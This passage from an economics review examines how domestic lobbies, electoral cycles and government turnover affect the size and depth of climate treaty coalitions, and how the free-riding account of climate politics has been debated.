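At a share of 0.3, the agreement gains two members and each member does more. But the 95 outsiders each do almost a quarter less, and total restraint falls by 14 units. If there were only ten states, the same lobby would raise the total from 16 to 23, because only five outsiders would be doing less. Marchiori and colleagues also find that the effect depends on the number of countries. When governments give money only a very slight weight, a business lobby stronger than its environmental rival lowers total emissions if there are fewer than 14 countries and raises them if there are more. This result slightly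 overstates the lobby's benefit, because it lets the coalition grow by fractions of a state. Until the lobby is strong enough to bring in a whole fourth member, it only lowers everyone's restraint.

Contributions explain only part of the coalition's growth. The lobby also reduces what each member has to do, and a modest commitment is easier to keep, as in Finus and Maus's argument that modesty may pay. If governments let lobbies influence their restraint but ignored contributions when deciding whether to join, the same equations would give four members at a share of 0.3 and five at a share of 0.5. At 0.5, the contributions therefore account for the other ten of the coalition's fifteen members.

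Each of the fifteen countries would gain about 31 units of national welfare by leaving, so a unitary state would leave. Its government stays because it would lose the same amount in contributions. The result is still good for nearly everyone. A member's national welfare is about 157, compared with 101.5 for a member of the three-state coalition without lobbies. At a share of 0.3, however, a member gets only 85, less than in the three-state coalition.

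### How much governments would have to value money

Assuming that a government gives contributions and welfare equal weight is a strong assumption. Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, fitted Grossman and Helpman's model to American trade protection in 1983. They estimated that the government gave welfare between 50 and 88 times as much weight as contributions, which they called surprisingly high.

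In the worked case, the outcome depends on the lobby's share multiplied by the weight of money relative to welfare. If that weight is 2 percent, even a lobby that represents every benefit from emitting leaves the coalition at three members and lowers restraint by only about 2 percent. A fourth state would join only if the weight reached about 17 percent.

An estimate for trade protection in one country forty years ago may have little bearing on climate treaties. If contributions also represent media campaigns, the right weight could be much higher, though nobody could then estimate it from campaign accounts. But the large coalitions in the table require governments far more responsive to lobbies than those Goldberg and Maggi found.

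The model also assumes that the government captures the whole gain from each bargain, leaving the lobby no better off than if it had stayed out of politics. Marchiori and colleagues consider this natural when two or more lobbies compete. The worked example has only one lobby, which might well keep some of the gain. The government would then earn less by raising the price.

### Paying for the decision to join

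Marchiori and colleagues also reverse the order, so that the lobbies make their offers before governments decide whether to join. The business lobby offers to pay each government to stay out, and the environmental lobby offers to pay it to join. Once the members are known, governments set their restraint without further lobbying.

The surprising result then disappears. A stronger business lobby shrinks the coalition and a stronger environmental lobby enlarges it. With equal weight on money and welfare, the paper's equations put the limit on the coalition's size at

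4(1 + y)/(1 + x) − 1

Without an environmental lobby, the coalition falls from three members to two when the business lobby's share is 0.3, and to one, meaning no agreement, when its share is 0.5. An environmental lobby that represented everyone who benefits from restraint and had no opponent would raise membership to seven.

The size of the coalition is again a poor guide to what it achieves. With a hundred states and a business share of 0.3, total restraint is 102 with the two-member coalition in the second version and 92 with the five-member coalition in the first. Lobbies in the second version do not lobby the 98 outsiders.

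In the first version, the government has committed itself before the lobby arrives and can use that commitment to demand more money. In the second version, it has made no commitment that it could use this way. Real lobbies can usually act at both points, a case Marchiori and colleagues leave to future research.

Their equations suggest that advance payments from lobbies would return the coalition to three members. In the coalition of fifteen, each government is indifferent between staying and leaving, but its business lobby is 56 units worse off than if the state were outside, so a very small payment would keep the state out. In a coalition of five with the same lobbies, a government gains 3.3 units from membership and its lobby loses 6, so the lobby can again pay the government enough to stay out. The same holds for every coalition of more than three members, whatever the lobby's share.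 With three members, the gain and the loss are equal, so the coalition shrinks no further, but each member does less than it would without lobbies. For a hundred states and a share of 0.5, total restraint would be about 71, instead of the 207 in the table.

The large coalitions therefore depend on business lobbies that stay quiet while the government joins and start paying only when it implements the treaty. Domestic opponents usually act sooner. The American Senate set its conditions for a climate treaty months before the Kyoto conference, and ratification gave opponents another chance afterwards. Wangler and colleagues proposed modelling ratification as a sequence of decisions, in which parliaments can ratify or wait while lobbies respond to an already drafted text. This approach would fit most treaties better than either version.

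### When countries have different lobbies

The calculations so far assume identical lobbies in every country. In *National political pressure groups and the stability of international environmental agreements*, Hagen, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard (2021) let the strength of lobbies vary between countries. In their model, lobbies also announce their offers before governments decide whether to join the agreement, and the same offer applies whether or not a government joins.

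The industry lobby offers the most for no restraint and less for each additional unit, so a member, which exercises more restraint than an outsider, collects less. Hagen and colleagues report that equally strong industry lobbies in all countries still make agreements more stable, and they take this as support for Marchiori and colleagues, but the support is weak. In their payoffs, equal industry lobbies have the same effect as a higher c. If the lobbies double the political cost of restraint, a member's gain from leaving a coalition of four falls from 1.5 to 0.75, but it still leaves, and the stable size is still three.

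Members of an agreement consider each other's benefits, so if an environmental lobby makes one member's government value restraint more, all members do more. Suppose three identical members each exercise 3 units of restraint, and a lobby doubles the value that one of their governments places on restraint. Each member then exercises 4 units, which raises their total from 9 to 12. The same lobby in a country outside the agreement would add only one unit. An industry lobby, by contrast, lowers restraint only in its own country.

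Differences between countries can also hold a larger coalition together if members can pay each other. A government under strong environmental pressure gains so much from the others' restraint that it can compensate them for staying. But the differences must be very large. In the simplest case, where one of ten otherwise identical states has an environmental lobby, the model's stability condition requires that state's government to value restraint about 19 times as much as each of the others. For a coalition of four, a little over four times is enough.

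Each member of the coalition of ten would then exercise about 28 units of restraint, when 10 would be best for the ten countries together. Their combined welfare would be lower than with no agreement. Governments in this model count contributions as gains, so an agreement can suit all of them without benefiting their citizens. Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that political gains need not be gains in welfare.

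The effect of an environmental lobby also depends on what it rewards. If it rewards only restraint at home, it makes the agreement less stable. The government then does more whether or not it joins, but the extra effort costs it more as a member, because members already do a lot and each further unit costs more than the last. If the lobby rewards restraint in other countries, joining becomes more attractive, because the other members take the lobby's wish into account only if the state is a member.

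All of this assumes that members maximise the sum of their political gains, including contributions. A French minister, for example, would have to care how much money German environmentalists give to German politicians. Wangler and colleagues called this a rather strong assumption in discussing an earlier model by Haffoudhi, in which industry contributions hold a global agreement together. Two of the three later made the same assumption in the 2021 model.

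An earlier study, Altamirano Cabrera's *Influence of Political Pressure Groups on the Stability of International Climate Agreements* (2007), put both kinds of lobby into a numerical model of climate coalitions called STACO. Members took into account how their emissions affected each other but gained nothing from foreign contributions. Lobbying could help to stabilise an agreement, and a member could collect money from industry, as in Marchiori and colleagues' first version. But according to Wangler and colleagues, agreements generally covered only some of the countries, and Altamirano Cabrera concluded that the stable agreement did little to tackle climate change. This evidence suggests that lobbying can bring more members into an agreement without cutting emissions much.

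### A treaty as protection from lobbies

Governments may also join a treaty to escape their lobbies. In a model of Harstad's, the energy sector can invest in technology that makes restraint cheaper. If it does, the government will demand more restraint, and the sector's total cost will be the same as before. An organised sector foresees this and doesn't invest, so restraint stays expensive and the government demands less of it.

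A treaty that fixes the country's restraint in advance removes this incentive, because high costs no longer buy a softer policy. Companies then invest, and membership brings the country a gain that it could not get on its own. A state will stay in a coalition of k members if the gain from this investment, in units of b²/c, is at least

(k − 1)(k − 3)/2

The required gain is 4 for a coalition of five and 31.5 for a coalition of ten. The second figure is large, given that full cooperation among ten states is worth 50 to each. Still, this argument supports deeper cooperation than the others, since members exercise the full restraint that is best for them collectively.

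Harstad sees similar logic in his result and in Marchiori and colleagues' first version, since in both a government gains from committing itself. But Harstad's government commits itself so that lobbying will not change its policy, whereas the government in Marchiori and colleagues' model joins the agreement and then lets the business lobby pay it to relax part of its restraint.

Harstad's argument works only if lobbies cannot undo the treaty later. He assumes that peer pressure and reciprocity between states will make governments comply, but notes that companies can lobby at the compliance stage and persuade a government to break its promise. If other states expect this, they will trust only smaller promises. The governments with the least control over their lobbies therefore have the most reason to want a binding treaty, but also the most trouble convincing others that they will comply with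 one.

### Pressure that brings a government nothing

In all these models, lobbies influence the government by giving it something it wants. The coalition of fifteen depends on this, because its governments accept costs to their countries in return for contributions. But a company can also threaten to close a plant or to finance the opposition at the next election, and membership would then bring the government more trouble instead of more money.

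In Hagen and colleagues' model, the industry lobby offers the government a payment that starts at a fixed sum and shrinks with each unit of restraint. This has the same effect as a penalty on restraint, and when every country has an equal industry lobby, the coalition stays at three members. The industry lobby enlarges the agreement only if its payments rise when the government joins.

Lobbies also supply information, true or misleading, that can change what a government believes about b and c. The models cannot represent this effect, because in them every government already knows both.

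### Green lobbies and Kyoto

The main statistical evidence concerns environmental lobbies. Fredriksson, Neumayer and Ujhelyi (2007), in *Kyoto protocol cooperation*, studied when 170 countries ratified the Protocol. They proposed that corruptible governments would respond more to any group that offers them something, including environmental lobbies. They found that more environmental lobbying made ratification more likely, especially where governments were more corrupt.

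This fits the second version of Marchiori and colleagues' model, in which lobbies pay governments to influence whether they join. Environmental lobbies lead states to join in that version too, and they are more effective when governments care more about money. In the first version, stronger environmental lobbies generally make states less willing to join.

However, the evidence is about membership, and most of the 170 countries had no emission target under Kyoto. Where ratification required no cuts, business lobbies had little reason to oppose it, and environmental groups may have met little resistance. Wangler and colleagues think the finding on corruption mainly concerns developing countries, where money from international organisations may help local environmental groups influence a corrupt government.

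They also doubt that corruption is a good measure of how open a government is to lobbying, since most lobbying is legal and European countries have powerful lobbies but little corruption. Fredriksson and Neumayer, who co-wrote the original study, later used data on up to 131 countries in *Corruption and climate change policies* (2016) and found that a country's accumulated history of corruption seemed to matter more for its climate policy than its current level. If so, corruption measured around the time of ratification may partly reflect the choices of much earlier governments.

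## Elections, changes of government and binding one's successors

A government that has resisted its lobbies and won its ratification vote may still lose the next election, leaving the treaty to people who did not negotiate it. The change of government matters even if both political parties value restraint equally, because each government may want its successors to show more restraint than it will itself. The state then has no single, stable goal, even though each government acts rationally.

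Successive governments may all agree that later governments should do more, while each makes an exception for its own term. This problem differs from ratification, where negotiators and ratifiers disagree at the same moment, and from lobbying, where a lobby pays the current government for the policy it wants.

### Restraint later but not now

Harstad and Kessler trace this inconsistency to disputes over public money. A party in office spends the budget on projects it likes, and it values money less when its rivals will spend it. Restraint now takes money from the party's own projects, while restraint after the next election may take money from its rivals' projects. The environmental benefit is worth the same to the party whoever is in power, so it finds future restraint more attractive than present restraint.

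Economists call this present bias, and β measures it. If a party expects to hold office half the time and values a dollar spent by its rivals at 40 cents, it values a dollar of the future budget at 70 cents on average, so its β is 0.7. A party's β falls when power changes hands more often or the parties disagree more about spending. Harstad and Kessler point out that politicians may also be biased towards the present because most people are.

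A government acting alone chooses a restraint level of b/c for its own term. It would like every later government to choose b/(βc), which is 43 percent higher at β = 0.7. But each later government faces the full cost during its own term, so it also chooses b/c. A treaty that takes effect after the current term is one way to hold later governments to the higher level.

### Joining to restrain one's successors

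In Harstad and Kessler's first version, members choose the level of restraint that is best for all of them together, as in the standard model. How much each state's restraint benefits the others depends on the spillover ratio s, the benefit to each other state divided by the benefit at home. Each of k members then exercises

q = (b/βc) × (1 + (k − 1)s)

and Harstad and Kessler conclude that the coalition is stable up to a size of

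2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/s²)

With no present bias, this gives the usual three members. With β = 0.7, it gives three members at s = 1, five at s = 0.2 and nine at s = 0.1.

The last two figures look too high, because the formula does not follow from the payoffs in the paper. In units of b²/(βc), those payoffs make the gain from staying in the coalition

(1 − β)²/2 − s²(k − 1)(k − 3)/2

The first term is the value of binding one's successors, and the second is the familiar disadvantage of belonging to a large coalition. Setting the gain to zero gives a formula with (1 − β)² where Harstad and Kessler have 1 − β². They seem to drop a term between two lines of their proof. A direct check with b = c = 1, β = 0.7 and s = 0.2 confirms the problem. A member of a coalition of five gets 2.31 by staying and 2.48 by leaving, not counting the other outsiders' restraint, which is the same either way.

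The table compares the two formulas. Restraint is in units of b/c, the amount a state exercises alone, and the last column uses the corrected coalition size.

| Spillover ratio s | Members, no bias | Members, β = 0.7, published formula | Members, β = 0.7, corrected formula | Restraint per member, no bias | Restraint per member, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
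| 0.1 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Under both formulas, the limit for a purely global good (s = 1) stays below 3.5 however strong the present bias, so a fourth state never joins. Governments want their successors to do somewhat more, but a deep agreement on a global good requires far more. Even with the most extreme bias, a fourth state joins only if restraint benefits the state that exercises it at least 1.7 times as much as it benefits each other state. At β = 0.7, the corrected formula requires almost six times as much.

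Present bias deepens the agreement even when s = 1. In the ten-state example, each of the three members exercises 4.3 units of restraint instead of 3, and total restraint rises from 16 units to almost 20. For a problem such as climate change, the argument therefore supports deeper commitments but not more members.

### Treaties that ask the same of everyone

Harstad and Kessler's second version is meant for conservation treaties that keep gaining members on unchanged terms. The Ramsar Convention came into force in 1975 with 23 states and now has 172. Each new party must add at least one wetland in its territory to the protected list. The sea turtle convention for the Americas has similarly grown from 11 members to 16.

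In the model, such a convention requires every member to raise its restraint by a fixed percentage above what it would do without a treaty. A state with no present bias refuses, as in the standard model. A present-biased government joins because it wants to bind its own successors, and it accepts any increase up to

2(1 − β)/β

At β = 0.8, a government would most like its successors to do 25 percent more than they would without a treaty. It will accept up to 50 percent more, because that is as far above its ideal as having no treaty is below it.

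This limit does not depend on s or on the number of members, so a convention can attract every state even when the good is purely global, but it achieves little in that case. If all ten states in the standard example do 50 percent more, total restraint is 15 units, slightly less than the 16 reached with a three-member deep agreement and no present bias. Such conventions suit problems like habitat loss, where most of the benefit goes to the state that acts.

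If β varies between countries, those with the lowest values join first. Governments change more often in democracies than in autocracies, so Harstad and Kessler think this fits the evidence that democracies sign more environmental treaties. But democracies also differ from autocracies in wealth and in how freely environmental groups can campaign, so the evidence is weak support for the prediction.

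### What stops a successor from breaking the promise

The analysis so far assumes that members keep their promises. Harstad and Kessler also consider the case where the only penalty for breaking them is that other members may abandon the treaty. They assume that a state that breaks the treaty returns to b/c permanently, so its government also loses the ability to bind later governments.

They illustrate this with governments that value the next period at 90 percent of the present one, a spillover ratio of 0.1, and partners that retaliate against a breach only half the time. Without present bias, their compliance condition then allows no coalition. At β = 0.7, up to 16 states could keep their promises. This number peaks at 18 when β is about 0.56 and falls to seven at β = 0.2. Below about 0.11, no treaty survives.

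A moderate bias helps because each government values the fact that the treaty binds later governments. A strong bias hurts because the treaty then requires more restraint, which rises with 1/β, and because the government in office bears the full burden this year while retaliation comes later. Even if retaliation is certain, β must exceed 1/δ − 1, where δ is the value of the next period relative to the present one. If δ is only 0.6, for instance because governments look no further than the next election, β must be above 0.67.

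Harstad and Kessler argue that a convention with a fixed obligation is easier to sustain because a state that withdraws loses the benefit of binding its later governments, regardless of what the other members do. This is true only if withdrawal takes time. A government that could withdraw immediately would save costs it bears in full, and at the 50 percent limit it would lose nothing.

The argument also requires treaties to be harder to undo than domestic laws. If a government could bind its successors by passing a law, it would not need a treaty, and Harstad and Kessler show that the stable coalition would go back to three members and conventions would attract none. They argue that domestic promises are weaker because a government that has broken one can make a fresh start without anyone else's agreement, whereas a government that breaks a treaty must persuade its partners to forgive it.

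Governments may have other ways to bind their successors, however. In *Climate Policies, Investments, and the Role of Elections*, Hagen and Kollenbach show that green investment subsidies can bind them, presumably because the next government inherits the renewable capacity investors have built. The better such domestic methods work, the less reason a government has to join a treaty for this purpose.

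### Treaties that only one party would obey

To bind its successors, a government needs a treaty that either party would obey. Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, argue that incumbents often prefer a treaty that one party would obey and the other would break. Such a treaty gives voters a reason to care who wins, and an incumbent can design it so that voters prefer the incumbent.

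In the working-paper version, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) consider one country that harms another and a treaty that imposes a sanction if the harm continues. After an election, the winner decides whether to comply or accept the sanction. Suppose a green party puts the cost of compliance at 4, the median voter, who decides the election, puts it at 6, and a brown party puts it at 8. Both parties would comply if the sanction were 9, and neither would if it were 3, so in both cases the treaty gives the voter no reason to prefer one party.

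Sanctions between 4 and 8 produce what Battaglini and Harstad call a weak treaty, because only the green party complies. A green incumbent sets the sanction just below 8, so that the voter would rather pay 6 for compliance under the green party than almost 8 for the sanction under the brown party. A brown incumbent sets it just above 4, so that the voter prefers the sanction to compliance, and therefore prefers the brown party. In both cases, the voter is about 2 better off with the incumbent.

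If the parties value office enough, they always sign a weak treaty, even when the two countries together would be better off without one. They also promise more than they would without an election, to make up for the chance that the brown party will win and not fully comply. Even without any sanction, an incumbent can produce the same result by investing just enough in green technology to make compliance worthwhile for the green party but not for the brown one.

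This could explain why governments sign so many agreements that achieve so little, but the model has only two countries, so it cannot predict how many would join. It also conflicts with Harstad and Kessler's account. Successors' freedom to break the treaty wins votes in the weak-treaty model, but it makes the treaty fail in Harstad and Kessler's model, where governments sign to limit what their successors can do.

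The main examples come from the Kyoto Protocol. The American negotiators first aimed to return emissions to their 1990 level, then accepted a 7 percent cut after Vice President Gore took charge. One senior official involved said Gore expected climate policy to win votes when he ran for president in 2000. In New Zealand, the conservative National government took part in the negotiations, Labour ratified the Protocol in 2002, and a later National government declined a second set of targets in 2012.

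These histories fit the model, but they do not show why governments acted as they did. A green party that simply cared more about the climate would also promise more and comply more often. The argument depends heavily on Gore's motives, and the evidence for them comes largely from anonymous interviews.

The timing of ratification provides broader evidence that elections matter. Werth's master's thesis, *Electoral Cycles and Environmental Cooperation* (2020), studied 36 rich democracies between 1975 and 2017. New governments that were greener than their predecessors tended to ratify soon after taking office, while re-elected governments waited until later in the term. Cazals and Sauquet had earlier found that governments often put off costly ratifications until after an election. These results show that elections affect when a state joins, but not whether they affect what it does afterwards.

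### Polarisation and traps

Spycher (2024), in *Elections and Political Polarisation*, lets the election winner decide whether to ratify. She measures polarisation by how far each party's valuation of environmental damage is from the median voter's. In her numerical example, a green incumbent can find a treaty that both parties would ratify only if each party's valuation is within about 20 percent of the median voter's, while a brown incumbent can find one when the difference is as large as about 79 percent.

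The difference arises because a green party will ratify most treaties that a brown government has negotiated, while a brown party refuses ambitious ones. A green incumbent must therefore negotiate a weaker treaty or risk having none ratified if it loses the election. Polarisation reduces treaty depth mainly by constraining the green party, which wants deeper treaties.

The direct electoral gains are small, though. In the same example, a treaty designed to divide the parties raises the incumbent's chance of re-election from 55 percent to 55.07 percent. An incumbent would have to value office very highly relative to climate policy to weaken a treaty for that gain.

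An incumbent can also use a treaty to reduce its successor's emission cuts. When polarisation is extreme, a brown incumbent may negotiate a treaty that it would not ratify itself but that a green successor would. In one of Spycher's cases, the successor would cut emissions by 9.5 percent without a treaty, and the other country by 5 percent. Under the treaty, the successor cuts only 2.9 percent and the other country 7.3 percent. The other country's extra cuts are just enough to make ratification worthwhile for the successor, but the two countries' combined cuts fall by almost a third.

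The incumbent accepts a slightly lower chance of re-election to limit its successor in this way. Harstad and Kessler mention an earlier version of Spycher's work in which the trap has the opposite purpose. In that version, the treaty is unpopular, and the brown incumbent wins votes because only its rival would ratify it.

The version in which a government limits its successor is fragile. It assumes that a government that ratifies cannot do more than the treaty requires, but emission targets normally set a maximum, and a country may emit less. When Spycher drops this assumption, the brown incumbent can no longer limit its successor. The strategy also fails if the other country expects a change of government, because that country would rather wait for the green party to cut emissions on its own.

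### Electing a reluctant negotiator

Voters can affect a treaty by choosing who negotiates it. Economists call this strategic delegation when voters pick someone whose preferences differ from their own to get a better result. Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), whose model Wangler and colleagues summarise, study two identical countries whose governments bargain over policy and payments to each other. They find that the median voter elects a government that cares less about the environment than he does.

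Such a government has less to lose if the talks fail, so the other side must offer it more. The standard payoff, with b = c = 1 and the two governments splitting the gains equally, shows how much damage this can do. If both governments value restraint at 1, as their voters do, each country exercises 2 units of restraint and each voter gets a payoff of 2. If the voters in one country elect a government that values restraint at only 0.4, each country exercises 1.4 units. But the other country now pays for the agreement, so the voters who elected the reluctant government get 2.45 and those in the other country get 1.19.

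Voters in the other country have the same incentive. When both electorates act on it, they elect governments that value restraint at about 0.57, and each country exercises 1.14 units of restraint. Governments that shared their voters' views would exercise 1 unit without any agreement, so strategic voting removes six-sevenths of what the agreement could have added. Voters in both countries end up worse off than if they had all voted sincerely.

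Buchholz, Haupt and Peters find that voters choose governments less concerned about the environment when countries sign an agreement than without one. Spycher (2026), in a later version of *Elections and Political Polarisation*, also finds that this motive favours brown governments. The effect is less clear when governments set policy without negotiating. In Roelfsema's model, voters may then elect politicians who care more about the environment than they do, and the countries can end up in a race to the top.

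Strategic delegation reduces depth, but these two-country models cannot show whether it would keep states out of a larger coalition. The models also assume that voters foresee how the talks will go and let that decide their vote, whereas in most elections voters choose a government for many other reasons.

### Leaving after a change of government

Canada's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol failed to restrain a later government even while the country remained a party. Jean Chrétien's Liberal government ratified the Protocol with a legally binding target of 6 percent below 1990 emissions. Stephen Harper's Conservatives took office in 2006, made little effort to meet the target and withdrew from the Protocol in 2011. By then, according to Battaglini and Harstad, Canada's emissions were more than 30 percent above the target.

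The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Obama joined in 2016 without a Senate vote. President Trump announced in 2017 that the country would leave, but under the agreement states could not give notice in the first three years and then had to wait another year. The exit took effect in November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. President Biden rejoined in early 2021. Trump gave notice again on returning to office in January 2025, and the second exit took effect a year later, in January 2026.

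The exit rules thus kept the United States in the Paris Agreement for most of Trump's first term, but formal membership put little pressure on its policy. Each country sets its own target, and no other country can penalise it for missing that target. The agreement relies on the embarrassment of falling short in public, and that embarrassment matters little to a government that has campaigned against the agreement.

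Harstad and Kessler's model predicts little self-binding on climate change, where most of the benefit goes abroad. A more serious difficulty is that its parties disagree about spending but agree about the environment. Each new government in the model wants to restrain the next one, so it has the same reason to keep the treaty as its predecessor had to sign it. Trump's government did not want later governments to do more on climate change. Harstad and Kessler suggest that a green government might sign a treaty because it fears a brown successor, but a brown successor is also the most likely to leave.

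*Re-election and Renegotiation*, by Buisseret and Bernhardt, uses the Paris Agreement as an example of a deal that a later government may not honour. In their model, the new government can renegotiate, and the date of the election affects whether the countries reach an agreement. Spycher reports that an incumbent hostile to the project signs only if the election is far away, while a friendly one signs only if it is near.

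A simpler explanation for withdrawal is that the agreement costs more than voters are willing to pay. Böhringer and Vogt compared the cost of meeting the Kyoto targets with the median voter's willingness to pay and found an especially wide gap in the United States. Such a gap could explain why a unitary state stays out of an agreement, but a unitary state would be unlikely to join the Paris Agreement, leave it, rejoin and leave again within ten years, as the United States did.

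The clearest evidence that treaties can bind successors comes from trade. Harstad and Kessler cite a study by Staiger and Tabellini, who found that the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade helped the American government keep domestic trade commitments that it could not have made on its own. Trading partners can respond to a broken promise with tariffs, which gives exporters at home a reason to defend the agreement. By contrast, when the United States first left the Paris Agreement, the other members stayed in and imposed no penalty.

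## Whether free riding is the main obstacle

The European Union, Canada and New Zealand ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, although the United States, then the largest emitter of greenhouse gases, had rejected it the year before. If their main worry had been that others would benefit from their cuts without making their own, the US rejection should have made them hesitate.

Aklin and Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that governments usually adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do. They reviewed the support for the free-riding account of climate politics, using quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites. They found the evidence weak for such an influential theory, and concluded that conflict within countries can explain the same record of climate policy.

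### The case against free riding

If free riding is the main obstacle, governments can be expected to make their policies depend on what others do, and to do little until a treaty restrains the free riders. Aklin and Mildenberger find instead that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and have done so with and without a treaty that deals with free riding. Finland, Norway and Sweden, for example, were all taxing carbon by 1991, a year before governments signed the climate convention.

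Distributive conflict, meaning conflict over who gains and who loses, could explain this record. A climate policy creates winners and losers at home, and the government adopts it when the winners are strong enough. Canada is a good example. One party ratified the Kyoto Protocol and another withdrew, although the United States stayed outside throughout. (By the time Canada left, its target had also become much harder to meet.)

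Aklin and Mildenberger add that free riding and distributive conflict are often observationally equivalent, meaning that both predict the same behaviour. This also limits their own conclusion. If we cannot use the record to tell the two explanations apart, it may show that climate policy can be explained without free riding, but not that free riding is unimportant.

### What free riders would do

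Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reject the article's starting point in a published comment, *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*. They point out that standard models of collective action predict neither reciprocity nor inaction without a treaty, so the two tests provide no evidence about free riding.

In the ten-state example, the seven outsiders exercise some restraint without a treaty and ignore what the three members do. Aklin and Mildenberger count such behaviour as evidence against the free-riding account, but the example shows that it is compatible with free riding, since each outsider does a tenth of what full cooperation would require.

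Some versions of the model do predict that a state responds to others, but by restraining itself less when they restrain themselves more, which is the opposite of reciprocity. If each unit of restraint lowers the value of the next by 5 percent of the starting value, a state cuts its own restraint by about 0.05 units for every extra unit from the others. Nobody could detect a response that small in the history of climate policy.

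The free-riding account thus predicts that countries will restrain their emissions too little, and examples of this are easy to find. Colgan, Green and Hale (2020) share Aklin and Mildenberger's doubts about the account, but they report in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* that few major emitters were on track for cuts that match the Paris Agreement's goals. Strong domestic opponents would also produce too little restraint, however, so low cooperation confirms neither explanation.

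In Harstad's repeated game, reciprocity explains why cooperation succeeds. States keep their promises because the others would stop cooperating if one of them cheated. The lack of retaliation after the American exits counts against that explanation, but it isn't evidence about why cooperation fails.

In the title of their 2023 reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger still claim that the evidence is missing. They could be right even if their two tests were the wrong ones. Kennard and Schnakenberg's objection makes the record compatible with free riding but doesn't provide evidence for it.

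### Two governments that do nothing

Suppose each of ten countries can adopt a policy that costs it 5 and brings every country a benefit of 1. One government weighs its country's costs and benefits correctly. Another is captured by the industry that would bear the costs, and counts those costs three times. The table shows how each government values the possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Free-riding government | Captured government |
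|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 | 0 |
| It acts alone | −4 | −14 |
| The other nine act and it does not | 9 | 9 |
| All ten act | 5 | −5 |

Both governments do nothing, and both are glad when others act. A researcher who looked only at their policies could not tell them apart.

An all-or-nothing offer would distinguish a free rider from a captured government. If the other nine countries promise to act only if this one does too, the free rider accepts, because 5 is better than 0, and the captured government refuses. The two would also differ if acting brought the country cleaner air worth 6, because the free rider would then act alone and the captured government still would not. Free riding is therefore a poor explanation when a government subsidises fossil fuel production at its own taxpayers' expense.

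Removing the industry's influence is a limited test, because a country can face both industry capture and free riding, and removing one may not visibly change what it does. Without that influence, the government would value acting alone at −4 instead of −14, but it would still do nothing because it would have become a free rider.

How a state responds to other countries' policies can also help show whether it is free riding. A free rider wants others to cut their emissions, but Saudi Arabia worked hard to undermine the scientific report behind the 1.5°C limit on warming. Colgan and colleagues call this obstruction rather than free riding, because climate action by any country would lower the value of Saudi oil. This is convincing evidence against free riding in this case, but it doesn't refute the unitary rational state. A unitary state that depends on oil revenue could have a negative b,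 and it would then be rational for it to oppose emissions cuts by any country.

Real governments have made offers somewhat like the one in the example. In 2010 the European Union pledged to cut emissions by 20 percent, and by 30 percent if other countries also acted. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) report in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* that more than 120 countries have Paris pledges that depend partly on foreign money or on what others do. These pledges are hard to reconcile with the claim that governments ignore one another. But they may also be meant for voters at home, and governments may not turn them into policy.

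Aklin and colleagues also cite a study by Rowan in which countries made more ambitious pledges when their trading partners adopted more climate policies, but not when the partners only pledged more. Reciprocity could explain this, and so could competition, because a carbon price hurts an industry less when its foreign rivals also pay one. Melnick, a political scientist, studies a third possibility, that governments learn from other countries' experience whether climate policies succeed. Learning encourages a government to follow other countries, while free riding encourages it to hold back, so both effects could be strong even if the overall response is weak.

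Competition makes it hard to choose between free riding and domestic conflict as the main obstacle. A steel company loses more from a carbon price when its foreign rivals pay none, so it has more reason to fight the policy and a better argument against it. The US Senate made that argument before Kyoto, when it demanded limits for developing countries. Domestic opponents may therefore be strong partly because other countries free ride. If so, their opposition should weaken as rivals adopt similar policies, although opposition from a coal company whose product the policy would eliminate should not.

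### When a policy changes the strength of its opponents

Colgan and colleagues explain how domestic conflict over climate policy changes over time. They divide wealth into climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields and cattle farms, and climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal property and fisheries. Climate policy lowers the value of the first kind and unchecked warming lowers the value of the second, so owners of each lobby for policies that protect what they own. Because wealth brings political influence, current policy also affects who will have the power to decide later policy.

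Suppose that opponents of climate policy have a strength of 60 and supporters 50, and that each year of a strict policy reduces the opponents' strength by a tenth. Without the policy, the opponents win every year. If something kept the policy in place for two years, their strength would fall to 54 and then to 48.6, and supporters could maintain the policy on their own. A temporary commitment would therefore have a lasting effect, whereas in the standard model it would have no lasting effect because b and c are fixed.

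In the theory, individual owners can also change sides, which Colgan and colleagues call flipping. Some car manufacturers that had resisted climate policy, for example, began to support it when they expected to profit from electric vehicles. When enough members of a group flip, or its leadership changes, the group itself may change its position, which they call realignment. Several large American companies left the US Chamber of Commerce over its conduct on climate change.

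But owners who cannot change sides may fight harder. In Bełchatów, a Polish city of about 60,000 people, a coal mine and its power plants employ 8,000 people directly and support most of the other residents. Residents would be defending a way of life as well as their wages. Colgan and colleagues call such conflicts existential because one side could lose everything, and they regard payments to the losers as a neglected part of climate policy. They report that the five largest private oil companies were spending over $200 million a year on climate lobbying.

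The theory is weaker on the owners of vulnerable assets. In 2017, institutional investors with $22 trillion in assets urged the G20 governments to support the Paris Agreement, but signing a letter takes little effort. According to a critique in the online publication E-International Relations, there is hardly any evidence that such owners have decided a country's position. If they had, the low-lying Netherlands should have led on climate policy, but it was rather tepid. The Maldives campaigned effectively in the negotiations but mostly failed to lead by its actions at home.

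The mechanism is also hard to start. Opponents with a strength of 60 have good reason to stop a policy that would reduce it to 48.6, and judging by the lobbying models, they would pay to keep the country out of a treaty altogether. The mechanism therefore needs an opening, such as an election that briefly puts supporters in charge, or opponents who underestimate the threat.

### Whether voters wait for other countries

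The two explanations could be connected through voters. If voters support restraint only when other countries share the burden, free riding abroad weakens the supporters of restraint at home.

*Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, 2022) reports an April 2019 survey of 2,000 people in each of France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Some respondents read that their own country would introduce a carbon tax, and others read that other major economies would do so too. Some also read what most experts thought the tax would achieve. The table shows the share that approved.

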